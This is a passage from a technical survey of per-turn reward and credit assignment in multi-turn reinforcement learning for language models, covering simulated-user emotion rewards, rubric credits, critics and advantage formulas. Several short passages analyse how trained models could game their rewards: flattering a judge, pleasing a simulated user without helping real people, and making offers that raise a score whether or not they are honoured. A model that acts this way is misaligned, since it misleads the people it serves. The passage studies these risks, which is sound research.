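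The result also holds from the middle of a conversation. The added rewards from turn k onward sum to −Φ(s_k), which depends on the state before the response and not on the response itself, so shaping works like a baseline. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the total reward the best policy can expect from each state. With that potential, the best response in any state has an expected reward of 0, and a worse one has a negative expected reward immediately, before the outcome is known. The rewards in *RUDDER* are similarly changes in a predicted final score.

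Potential-based shaping would not help standard GRPO, which adds up all the rewards in a conversation. The conversations in a group start from the same state, so shaping changes each total by the same constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes that constant. Shaping can help only if the training method gives each turn its own advantage.

### The state in which a conversation ends

The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second ending is better without shaping, but shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. The policy will therefore prefer the wrong ending whenever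 γ is above about 0.1.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a trajectory stops, even if a step limit cut it short. In the comfort example, the last response would then get 0 − 30 = −30 instead of 20. This penalizes a response that raised the user's comfort, but it cancels the progress rewards from earlier turns, so the shaping rewards add up to −20 wherever the conversation ends. Leaving out the shaping reward for the last step isn't enough, because a misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

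### A simulated user's emotion as the final reward

Real users don't report a comfort score after each message, but a language model playing the user can. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model in conversations with simulated users from SAGE, a test of emotional support. Each user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message to match.

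The reward was the last emotion score divided by 100, so a conversation that ended at 70 received 0.7. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the score follows from explicit reasoning about the user's personality and goals. But the score is still a language model's estimate of how a person would feel, with no answer key to check it against.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios, with conversations of up to ten turns. Some versions had to reason in writing before each reply. The table shows scores on SAGE's test and on a similar test with everyday chat. A conversation counts as failed if the user's final score is below 10.

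| Training | Emotional support | Failed support conversations | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4. The best version's own score on a set of maths problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. A single graded reward at the end was therefore enough for a large improvement over ten turns. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what this simulator responds to.

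The simulated user's behaviour also affected how much the model learned. Wang and colleagues built a more demanding user that was more reserved about its feelings and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. After PPO training with this user, the model scored 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without it. Models trained with the ordinary user did better even when tested with the demanding one. Among models that reasoned, those trained with the ordinary user scored 59.6 on this test, compared with 44.7 for those trained with the demanding user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. Hard maths prompts pose a similar problem because nearly every attempt gets the same low reward.

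The researchers also sorted replies by strategy and averaged the change in the user's emotion score after each kind. In the best version, advice lowered the score by about 4 points on average at the start of training and raised it by the end, although the model still rarely gave advice. The change at each turn was therefore available during training, but the researchers based the reward only on the last score.

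### Changes in emotion and trust as turn rewards

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such changes in the reward. Each simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. The two can move separately, as when a customer calms down but still doesn't trust the company.

In each of the 2,222 scenarios, of which 213 are for testing, the model has to comfort someone, keep to a limit under pressure, regain trust after its own mistake, or get to know a stranger. Each scenario defines a realistic success and a clear failure. Suppose the user's anger starts at 75, with 30 as success and 95 as failure. Ending at 48 then scores (75 − 48)/(75 − 30) = 0.6, and ending at 85 scores (75 − 85)/(95 − 75) = −0.5. The outcome reward is the average of this score and the corresponding score for the relationship.

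Each turn also gets a reward for the change it brings:

r = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

The simulator already produces both numbers, so this needs no extra judge. Zhu and colleagues combine the turn rewards with the usual GRPO advantage for the whole conversation:

advantage of the turn = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (r − average r in the conversation)

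The factor of 15 is needed because the turn rewards differ by only a few hundredths. The table shows an invented three-turn conversation.

| Turn | Change in anger | Change in relationship | Turn reward | Addition to the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +6 | 0.08 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +6 | +2 | −0.02 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | 0.03 | 0 |

If the conversation as a whole has an advantage of 0.5, the three turns get 1.25, −0.25 and 0.5. The additions always sum to zero, so they only move credit between turns. A helpful turn can therefore lose credit if the other turns in the same conversation helped more.

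Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The scores are multiplied by 100, and 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start.

| Training | Average | Comforting | Keeping to a limit | Regaining trust | Getting to know someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | 14.6 |
| Without turn rewards | −4.9 | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | 22.6 |
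| Turn rewards without subtracting the average | 10.0 | 23.6 | −2.0 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Full method | 22.4 | 43.5 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 37.8 |

The turn rewards made the largest difference, raising the score by 27.3 points over the outcome reward alone. If the average is not subtracted, each conversation's mean turn reward acts as a second outcome reward. The score was then 12.4 points lower, losing nearly half of that gain.

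In one test scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the limit is 14 days. The original model repeats the rule at every turn, and the customer's anger ends at 91. The trained model asks what went wrong with the product, finds out that a feature is missing, and offers to report it and credit the customer for the lost time. The anger ends at 52. But the state measures only how the customer feels, so the offer would raise the score whether or not the company honoured it.

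Longer replies don't explain the gains. The original model's replies grew from 78 to 161 characters over eight turns, while the trained model's averaged no more than 130 at any turn.

The choice of simulator matters more. Qwen3-Max played the user in training. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user in testing, the trained model's score dropped from 22.4 to 16.6, still far above the untrained model's −23.7. On SAGE's test, it improved from 16.3 to 28.7. The *RLVER* model started from a similar score and reached 79.2, but it had trained with the same kind of simulated user that the test uses. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain is limited to the kind of simulated user the model trained with.

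Models also rank higher when they simulate the user themselves. Among 15 models on the test, Qwen3-Max came third when it simulated the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it simulated the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did.

Zhu and colleagues also had 42 people play the user and chat with two models side by side, in 4,416 comparisons. The resulting ranking of the 15 models correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max and at 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is good evidence that the simulators can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence about the trained models, which were not among the 15. A model trained to please a simulator could score well with it without doing equally well with people.

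### MICA's distance to a satisfied user

*MICA* uses the change in the user's state as the whole reward. The researchers adapted EMPA, a test in which one language model plays a user who needs emotional support and another judges each reply. The judge tracks three needs: to feel understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. The user's state has one number for each, and all three are 0 when the user is satisfied. The distance from that point is

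distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a response is the distance before it minus the distance after it. Suppose a user needs to feel understood and comforted, and the judge raises the number for each need by 1 after the first response. The second response sounds cold, so the judge lowers the number for comfort.

| Point in the conversation | State | Distance | Reward for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
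| Start | (−3, −4, 0) | 5.00 | – |
| After the first response | (−2, −3, 0) | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| After the second response | (−2, −4, 0) | 4.47 | −0.87 |

Under this formula, a response earns more for meeting a greater need. From the starting state, one point of comfort reduces the distance by 0.76, while one point of understanding reduces it by 0.53. One point of encouragement to act, which this user doesn't need, increases the distance by 0.10. Comfort can therefore earn more than practical advice given at the wrong moment, provided the judge has identified the needs correctly.

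Each turn is rewarded for how much it reduces the user's distance from satisfaction, because the distance that remains depends mostly on what happened earlier. Suppose one response brings a very distressed user from a distance of 10 to 6, and another takes a nearly satisfied user from 1 to 2. A simpler reward, the remaining distance with a minus sign, would give them −6 and −2, so the harmful response would score higher. Rewarding the reduction in distance gives them +4 and −1, which puts them in the right order.

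The researchers compared the two rewards on Qwen3-8B, which scored 13.3 on EMPA before training. When they compared each response with all the others in its group of conversations, training on the remaining distance raised the score to only 18.2, while training on the change in distance raised it to 38.5. The remaining distance is usually smaller later in a conversation, so rewarding it gave later responses an advantage because of their position. Comparing only responses with the same turn number removed most of this advantage, and the scores were then 31.5 for the remaining distance and 34.0 for the change.

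### Immediate and later effects

The change in distance measures only the immediate effect of a response, but a question that makes the user briefly uncomfortable may lead to progress later. *MICA* therefore also calculates the return from each turn onward, with a discount factor of 0.95.

The researchers found that returns differed systematically between early and late turns, while immediate rewards did not. They therefore compare each return only with returns at the same turn number in the other conversations that began from the same prompt. They compare each immediate reward with those of all turns in all these conversations, which gives a much larger sample. The advantage is the average of the two:

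A = ½ × (return − mean at that turn) / (standard deviation at that turn) + ½ × (reward − mean of all turns) / (standard deviation of all turns)

The table applies this to the conversation above (A) and an invented second one (B), in which the two responses earn 0.5 and 1.0.

| Response | Reward | Return | From the return | From the reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 | 1.39 | 0.56 | −1.00 | +1.04 | +0.02 |
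| A, turn 2 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −1.00 | −1.61 | −1.30 |
| B, turn 1 | 0.50 | 1.45 | +1.00 | −0.01 | +0.50 |
| B, turn 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.79 |

The first response in conversation A had the best immediate effect, but its advantage is close to zero because the conversation then went badly. The second response may have caused this, in which case the first is wrongly penalized. With only four conversations per prompt, as in the actual training, such mistakes are hard to avoid. Responses with the same turn number also follow different histories, so comparing them is only a practical substitute for sampling several responses to the same history.

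Combining immediate rewards with returns worked better than using either alone. Qwen2.5-7B's EMPA score was 50.8 with immediate rewards, 54.5 with returns and 58.2 with both. In a separate series of runs, giving returns more weight led to longer conversations, from an average of 27 turns with no weight on returns to 32 with all the weight on them. The researchers see the longer conversations as a sign of sustained support, though some users may prefer to feel better sooner.

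### Results with the same rewards allocated differently

The researchers trained four models on up to 727 scenarios, tested them on EMPA's 30 private cases, and averaged the results over three runs. For comparison, they trained with GRPO using the same rewards for the change in distance, but summed the rewards and gave every turn the same advantage. A third method set each turn's advantage by comparing only its immediate reward with those of all turns in the training batch.

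| Model | Untrained | GRPO, rewards summed | Immediate rewards only | *MICA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO had the same simulated users, judge and rewards, so its lower scores are due to how it allocates the rewards in training. The rewards in a conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. All conversations in a group start at the same distance, so GRPO was in effect training on the final state alone. Allocating the rewards to individual turns raised scores by 8 to 30 points over this outcome reward.

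For Qwen2.5-7B, most of that gain came from giving each turn its own immediate reward. For the three other models, this accounted for about half of the gain or less, and the rest came with *MICA*'s full method. The immediate-reward method was based on a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, but the choice of algorithm explains little of the gain, since REINFORCE++ with summed rewards scored within 3.5 points of GRPO for every model.

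Gains were much smaller on other tests. On EmoBench, which has multiple-choice questions about emotions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 51.5% to 54.2% and Qwen3-32B from 56.5% to 58.2%. On EQ-Bench, where a language model judges role-play and analysis, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 54.5 to 55.8 and Qwen3-32B from 74.0 to 75.7. Smaller gains are expected because these tests measure other skills. But EMPA's final test also uses the same three needs and scoring method as the training, so some of the large gains may be specific to that scheme.

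The results are less likely to be specific to one judge because Qwen3-235B played the user and judged the replies in training, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in the final test. The researchers also repeated the training with two other judges.

| Judge in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 84.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 56.8 | 83.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.5 | 83.4 |

MiniMax-M2.5 gave higher rewards than the other judges throughout training, but this hardly affected the results, presumably because the advantages depend only on comparisons between scores from the same judge.

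The researchers also had the judges score the same replies and compared the directions of the resulting changes in state. Every pair of judges had a similarity of at least 0.78, where 1 means the same direction. This measure ignores the size of a change, so scores of (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) count as perfect agreement. In a sample conversation with a trained model, the judge gave (1, 1, 1) to 11 of the 12 replies. If such scores are common, judges can agree closely on direction and still disagree on which replies helped most.

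Judging every turn also takes time. For the two smaller models, scoring all the replies for one training step with Qwen3-235B took about 30 minutes. The researchers consider the need for such detailed feedback a key limitation because it is hard to get outside a simulation.

### Why the shaping theorem doesn't protect these rewards

*MICA*'s reward resembles potential-based shaping, with the negative distance as the potential. But the theorem by Ng and colleagues shows that shaping does not distort a separate task reward, such as the 100 points for reaching the goal, and *MICA* has no separate task reward. If the final potential were set to 0, as the theorem requires, every conversation from a given start would have the same undiscounted total reward, and the model could not learn which outcomes are better.

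Without that condition, the undiscounted rewards add up to the total change in the judged state. A policy that maximises this sum minimises the final distance as measured by the judge. If the judge scores flattery as comfort, flattering the user becomes part of the goal, and the policy is not guaranteed to be best for real users.

The telescoping sum still prevents the simplest kind of reward farming. A model that upsets the user by one unit of distance and then repairs the damage gains nothing overall, and with a discount factor of 0.95 it takes a small loss (−1 + 0.95 = −0.05). But this applies only to the judged state. If the judge gives full credit for every apology and overlooks some of the hurtful remarks, the judged distance can shrink while the real user gets no happier.

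*EIBench* has a separate outcome reward, but the theorem doesn't cover its method either. The theorem assumes that training evaluates each action by all the rewards that follow it. In *EIBench*, a turn's extra credit depends only on the immediate change, so an honest refusal that angers the user loses credit even if it leads to a better conversation. The outcome reward can make up for this only if its advantage is large enough. The same simulated user produces both the outcome score and the turn rewards, so they can share mistakes.

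### Rewarding new evidence for a rubric

The same idea works without a user's emotional state if something else can measure progress. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, trained an agent that searches the web, reads pages and writes a report. For each item in the report's rubric, a judge keeps a history of the supporting evidence the agent has found so far, and gives a newly read page credit only for what it adds:

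- 0 for no new support
- 0.2 for partial new support
- 0.5 for valuable new evidence

Each turn earns the sum of its credits for all items, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the tenant wants a report on recovering a deposit, and the rubric asks for the landlord's deadline and the permitted deductions. The first page states the deadline and earns 0.5. A second page that only repeats the deadline is just as relevant but earns 0. A third page that adds an exception to the deadline and a full list of deductions earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

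A search earns credit when the agent later reads a page the search found and that page adds support for rubric items. Similarly, the question about the father gets credit for what the user reveals in reply. If the agent doesn't open the page, the text shown in the search results can still earn 0.1 for each rubric item it supports.

Training compares these credits across all research turns in a group of eight attempts and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the finished report. The final turn, in which the agent writes the report, gets only the GRPO advantage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.7 on four research benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for GRPO alone.

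This gain depended on the history. On three of the benchmarks, removing the turn credits lowered the average by 3.5 points, and keeping them but ignoring the history lowered it by 3.0. Rewarding relevant pages without checking whether they added anything was about half a point better than not rewarding turns. Removing the report's advantage from the research turns lowered the average by 2.3 points, so the turn credits could not replace the outcome reward.

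The agent also learned to research more efficiently. When limited to eight research turns, it scored 67.7 on one benchmark, while the GRPO agent's best score was 66.4, with twelve turns. The shorter research saved more time than judging each turn added, so training took about 15% less time than with GRPO.

It is easier to check whether a page supports a stated requirement than whether a reply has comforted someone, so these credits are probably more reliable than an emotion score. But the evidence in the history can never shrink, whereas *MICA*'s distance can either fall or rise. A page with false information that misleads the agent therefore earns 0, the same as a page that repeats what the agent already knows.

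## Turning per-turn scores into training updates

Once each turn has a score, the training algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which set how strongly it reinforces each response. The same scores can make a response more or less likely, depending on the conversion.

### Four uses of the same scores

Suppose a judge scores the three turns of a conversation 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. In the first turn, the model asks a plain question, and the user's answer reveals the real problem. In the second, the model makes a good suggestion based on that answer, and in the third it ends the conversation politely. The policy's average score across conversations is 0.2 per turn.

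The simplest method gives every turn the conversation's total score. In this example, the total is 0.9 and the average conversation scores 0.6, so every turn gets an advantage of +0.3. GRPO does the same, but also divides the advantage by the standard deviation.

Training can instead compare each turn's immediate reward with the average of 0.2, or compare each turn's return, the discounted sum of rewards from that turn on, with the average return at the same turn. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20, and the averages are 0.54, 0.38 and 0.20.

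A learned value baseline replaces those averages with predictions from a critic, the second network that PPO trains. The critic uses the history before each response to predict the return. Suppose it predicts 0.54, 0.75 and 0.30. The second prediction is high because the user has just explained the problem, so most responses would do well.

| Turn | Reward | Same total | Immediate reward | Return | Return with a learned baseline |
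|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: plain question | 0.1 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| 2: good suggestion | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.03 |
| 3: polite ending | 0.2 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

Training on the immediate reward is short-sighted because it makes the model less likely to ask the question, even though the suggestion depended on the user's answer. Immediate rewards would be enough only if the user's later messages did not depend on the conversation so far, according to *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), a paper on choosing which of several language models should answer each turn.

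The return credits the question for what followed, but the suggestion still gets the largest advantage, partly because the question had made a good suggestion easy. The learned baseline removes most of this extra credit from the suggestion, but only if the critic is accurate. If the critic had predicted the average return at every turn, the last two columns would be the same.

A critic also lets training control how far ahead it looks. Generalized advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, starts from how much better a turn went than predicted:

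δ_k = R_k + γV_(k+1) − V_k

V_k is the critic's prediction before turn k. The method then adds the δ of each later turn, multiplied by γλ once for each step from turn k to that turn. With λ = 1, this gives the last column of the table. With λ = 0, it gives +0.23, +0.12 and −0.10, because the method judges each turn only by its own reward and the critic's next prediction. A lower λ reduces noise from later turns but increases the effect of the critic's errors.

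### Comparing responses to different histories

Without a critic, the baseline has to come from other conversations, which diverge after the first reply. In the example, the suggestion follows a frank answer from the user, but the responses that average 0.38 follow other messages. The comparison therefore partly measures how easy the situation was.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) looks for situations that recur. Its method, GiGPO, searches the trajectories in a group for identical states and compares the actions taken from each one. In an online shop, for example, several attempts may reach the same product page, where one buys the product and another goes back to the search results. *State2State* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as a sum:

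advantage of the action = advantage of the trajectory + ω × advantage among actions from the same state

The weight ω sets how much the second comparison counts. GiGPO needs no extra trajectories, but it needs states to repeat. If none do, the second comparison adds zero and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. In a free conversation, the only history that reliably repeats is the opening message. The GiGPO paper suggests matching similar rather than identical states, but leaves this for later work. Approximate matching could group users who write similar messages but need different things.

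Branching creates the matching states deliberately, by returning to a point in the conversation and trying several responses. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) uses branching for emotional support. At each turn, it restores the simulated user's state and continues the conversation from the current response to measure that response's effect on the user. Looking two turns ahead worked best. A shorter look-ahead can miss delayed effects, while a longer one adds noise from later responses. With the same total number of turns, branching worked better than sampling whole conversations and giving every turn the same advantage.

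Limiting the look-ahead also limits the computation needed. Trying four responses at each of ten turns and following each for two more turns takes 120 model responses if the branches do not split again, far fewer than full branching would need.

However, the restored state must be the same. Zhang notes that feeding the text of a conversation back into a model does not exactly restore the model's internal state, and doesn't restore an outside environment at all. The survey recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their results differ. A difference between two responses is informative only if it is clearly larger than this variation.

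### A critic that can read the answer

A critic doesn't need matching conversations, because it can score a response using the preceding conversation. But it has to learn what counts as good progress, which is hard when the user has not yet revealed the relevant facts.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic those facts during training. The paper introduces ColBench, a set of tasks in which a model works with a simulated person for up to ten rounds. In one task, the model writes a Python function from a vague description and has to ask about the missing details. The simulated person answers using a reference version of the function. The final reward is 1 or 0, depending on ten hidden tests. In the other task, the model designs a web page, and the final reward is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

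The critic can also read the reference solution. If the reference function handles empty inputs as a special case, the critic can recognise a question about empty inputs as useful before the tests have run. The policy has to learn to ask such questions without access to the reference solution.

The critic is a language model that learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better result than the other. It scores each turn based on the average log-probability it gives to the tokens of the response. Training uses the same preference formula as for reward models, but with the sum of a conversation's turn scores in place of a single score. This raises the sum for the better conversation relative to the worse one.

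The turn scores then serve as rewards for training the policy. Zhou and colleagues use log-probabilities because they found that the more common design, a new output layer that predicts a value, generalised poorly from limited data. Both stages use 15,000 previously collected conversations for programming and 6,000 for web design, so the method needs no new interaction with people.

Zhou and colleagues report success and win rates 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn methods. The trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, matched or exceeded GPT-4o on these tasks. As in return decomposition, the outcomes constrain only the sum of the turn scores, so how that sum is divided among turns still depends on how well the critic generalises. Advice also has no reference solution. A simulated user's hidden profile might replace one in training, but the critic would give higher scores to questions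 that suit the profile, even if real users don't resemble it.

### Credit for turns and for tokens

A response that gets a high advantage may still contain a poor sentence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs. One predicts the return before each response and the other predicts it before each token. The two sets of predictions give each response a turn advantage and each of its tokens a token advantage, which the method combines as follows:

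advantage = turn advantage + α × (token advantage − mean token advantage in the response)

Suppose the turn advantage is +0.4 and the response has three tokens with advantages of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. With α = 1, subtracting their mean of +0.2 and adding the turn advantage gives combined advantages of +0.7, +0.1 and +0.4. These still average +0.4, so the token advantages only shift credit within the response. Adding the token advantages without subtracting their mean would raise the average to +0.6 and count the response's quality twice.

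This subtraction made a large difference in a test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

| Advantage used to train the policy | Purchases that fully met the request |
|---|---|
| Turn only | 59.8% |
| Token only | 67.4% |
| Turn plus token, added directly | 55.0% |
| Turn plus token, mean subtracted | 72.8% |

All four versions used a critic trained on both kinds of value. With a critic trained only on turns, the turn-only version reached 68.0%, so the benefit of combining the two is closer to 5 points than to 13.

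In the main comparison with the same model, the full method succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 67.4% for GiGPO and 56.8% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the figures were 91.9%, 86.1% and 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead over GiGPO on WebShop shrank to 0.8 percentage points (76.0% compared with 75.2%). Chen and colleagues took the GiGPO and GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper. They trained each of their own models once and tested it three times.

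The method also weakens the usual argument that critics take too much compute. Its critic kept only the first two of the model's 28 layers, which reduced the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. This smaller critic also worked better than one with all 28 layers.

### Credit for each item in a rubric

Rubrics can also divide credit within a response, because different sentences may satisfy or fail different items. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted items, acknowledging the father's illness and not telling the user what to decide, and half of the responses in a group satisfy each. A response that satisfies only the first gets the group's average score, so GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of zero.

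Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, calculate the credit for each item separately:

credit for item j = w_j × (c_j − share of the group that satisfies item j) / Σ w

As before, w_j is the item's weight and c_j is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 otherwise. The response above gets +0.25 for the first item and −0.25 for the second. To find the tokens each credit applies to, the method compares the policy's predictions for every token with and without the rubric item in the prompt, and gives more of the credit to tokens where the predictions change most. The average credit over the response stays the same. If this works, the sentence about the father becomes more likely and the one that tells the user what to decide becomes less likely.

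Such conflicts, in which at least one item's credit had the opposite sign from the response's overall advantage, occurred in about 55% of medical responses and 50% of scientific ones. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions and averaged the model's scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Standard rubric reward | 60.3% |
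| Credit for each item, spread over the relevant tokens | 64.5% |
| The same amounts of credit, moved to random tokens | 53.1% |

The last row shows that varying the credit within a response is harmful if the wrong tokens receive it. Most of the benchmarks use a language model to grade responses, but the gain also appeared on multiple-choice medical questions (77.6% compared with 73.8% for the standard rubric reward). The experiments used single answers, so they don't show how well the method would work when combined with per-turn credit.

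### Where to place the rewards

Wei and colleagues tested three ways of placing rewards: rewarding only the final outcome, adding up all rewards at the end, and giving each reward at its own turn. For GRPO, they used a two-turn task in which the model searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. A successful search call earns 0.2, and finding the answer in the search results earns up to 0.5.

Their method compares the search turns with one another and the final answers with one another. The first turn gets its own advantage plus the discounted advantage of the final answer, and the second turn, which is the final answer, gets only its own. The comparison between searches is fair because they all follow the same question. Each further turn would multiply the number of trajectories by the group size, so the researchers used PPO for longer tasks.

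| Algorithm and task | Final outcome only | Added up at the end | At each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two-turn search | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| GRPO, search with up to four turns | 35.0% | 41.0% | – |
| PPO, search with up to four turns | 43.2% | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| GRPO, Sokoban | 7.8% | 25.8% | – |
| PPO, Sokoban | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

The figures for longer searches are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks. Three of these averages differ slightly from those printed in the paper. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

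The two-turn search is the clearest test of reward placement because the two graded versions used the same kinds of reward. The 0% in that row is mostly because the model trained only on the final outcome stopped using the search tool and rarely followed the required format.

The comparison on longer searches is less clear. The per-turn rewards came from a judge that had the correct answer and gave points for useful results and correct formatting, minus 0.1 for every search so far. The version with rewards added up at the end used different rewards, and its scores came from another paper. Better formatting probably explains part of the per-turn version's lead, since it followed the output format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the version trained on the outcome alone.

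In theory, the timing of the rewards should hardly matter for PPO on these searches. The researchers set both γ and λ to 1, so the advantage is the sum of all later rewards minus the critic's prediction. If all the rewards come at the end, that sum includes rewards the model has already earned, but an accurate critic would predict them too, so the subtraction would cancel them. Placing each reward at its own turn should therefore help mainly by making the sum easier for the critic to predict.

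Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each trajectory into turns and running PPO on each turn as an independent example. With per-turn rewards, the average score on the seven benchmarks fell from 44.7% to 29.3%. The models often earned high rewards for intermediate turns but gave wrong final answers, as one would expect from short-sighted training. But splitting also lowered the score from 43.2% to 33.5% when the reward depended only on the outcome, so short-sightedness doesn't explain the whole loss.

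### UserRL's eight environments

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about turn-level credit. They built eight environments in which a model works with a simulated user for up to 16 turns, and trained on the first five in the table.

| Environment | Task | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Learn a user's preferences and book a trip | 0.2 for a relevant question or search, up to 1 for a good choice |
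| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | An explanation that beats the best so far |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | The correct answer |
| TauGym | Complete a customer's request with tools | Completing the task |
| PersuadeGym | Change the user's opinion | A shift in the user's stance |
| IntentionGym | Find out what a vague request leaves out | Uncovering a missing detail |
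| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | The correct guess |
| SearchGym | Answer a question by searching the web | The correct answer |

Many turns earn nothing. In TelepathyGym, a question that rules out half the possibilities gets 0, and only the correct guess gets 1.

The researchers separated two choices. The first was how to score the whole conversation, either by adding up its rewards or by discounting later ones with γ = 0.8. The second was which signal to give each turn:

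- The raw signal is the turn's own reward.
- The equal signal is the same for every turn. Qian and colleagues compare it to GRPO, which implies that each turn gets the score of the whole conversation.
- The return also counts later rewards, discounted as before.
- The exponential signal maps rewards from 0 to 1 onto a range from 0.5 to 1, so that a turn without a reward still gets 0.5.

Training with the raw signal collapsed quickly, so they left it out of the main comparison. They tested four of the remaining combinations on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained each model on about 1,000 conversations produced by GPT-4o. Without this step, training levelled off early. The table shows average scores over all eight environments.

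| Signal for each turn | Score for the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Return | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The untrained 4B model scored 0.293 and GPT-4o scored 0.445. Discounting the conversation's score instead of adding up its rewards raised the result by about 0.06 for both models. Giving turns different signals lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.04. Qian and colleagues conclude that the scoring of the whole conversation matters more than the differences between turns.

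Discounting probably helps by creating differences between successful conversations. If one conversation in TelepathyGym ends with the correct guess at turn two and another at turn ten, the rewards in each sum to 1. Their discounted scores are 0.8 and 0.13, so a group in which every conversation succeeds still provides a training signal. This favours speed, which makes sense in a guessing game but less sense in a conversation with someone deciding whether to move away from an ill father.

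The averages also depend heavily on TravelGym, which accounts for 471 of the 1,010 test cases and about half of the gain from discounting. Each combination appears to have been trained only once per model, and the ranking of the exponential signal and the return differs between the two models.

Five doctoral students later played the user in two of the environments, and the best models scored higher with them than with GPT-4o in that role. In TelepathyGym, the 8B model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The students gave helpful hints, while GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", so the higher scores are weak evidence about the choice of reward.

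### Single turns compared with whole conversations

Part of UserRL's result may come from how it calculates advantages:

advantage of turn t = (signal for turn t − mean score of the conversations) / standard deviation of those scores

The mean comes from whole conversations, even when the signal is for a single turn. For example, the earlier conversation had rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so with γ = 0.8 its discounted score is 0.1 + 0.48 + 0.128 = 0.708. The table shows each turn's advantage before the division, assuming this score equals the group's average.

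| Turn | Reward | Equal | Raw | Return | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.02 |

Training on the raw signal discourages every turn of an average conversation, including the good suggestion. Qian and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that unrewarded turns get no advantage, even if they helped, but their formula gives such turns a negative advantage whenever the group's mean is above zero. If half of the conversations in TelepathyGym succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, ignoring discounting. Every question then gets −1 and only the correct guess gets +1, so training discourages the questions that made the guess possible.

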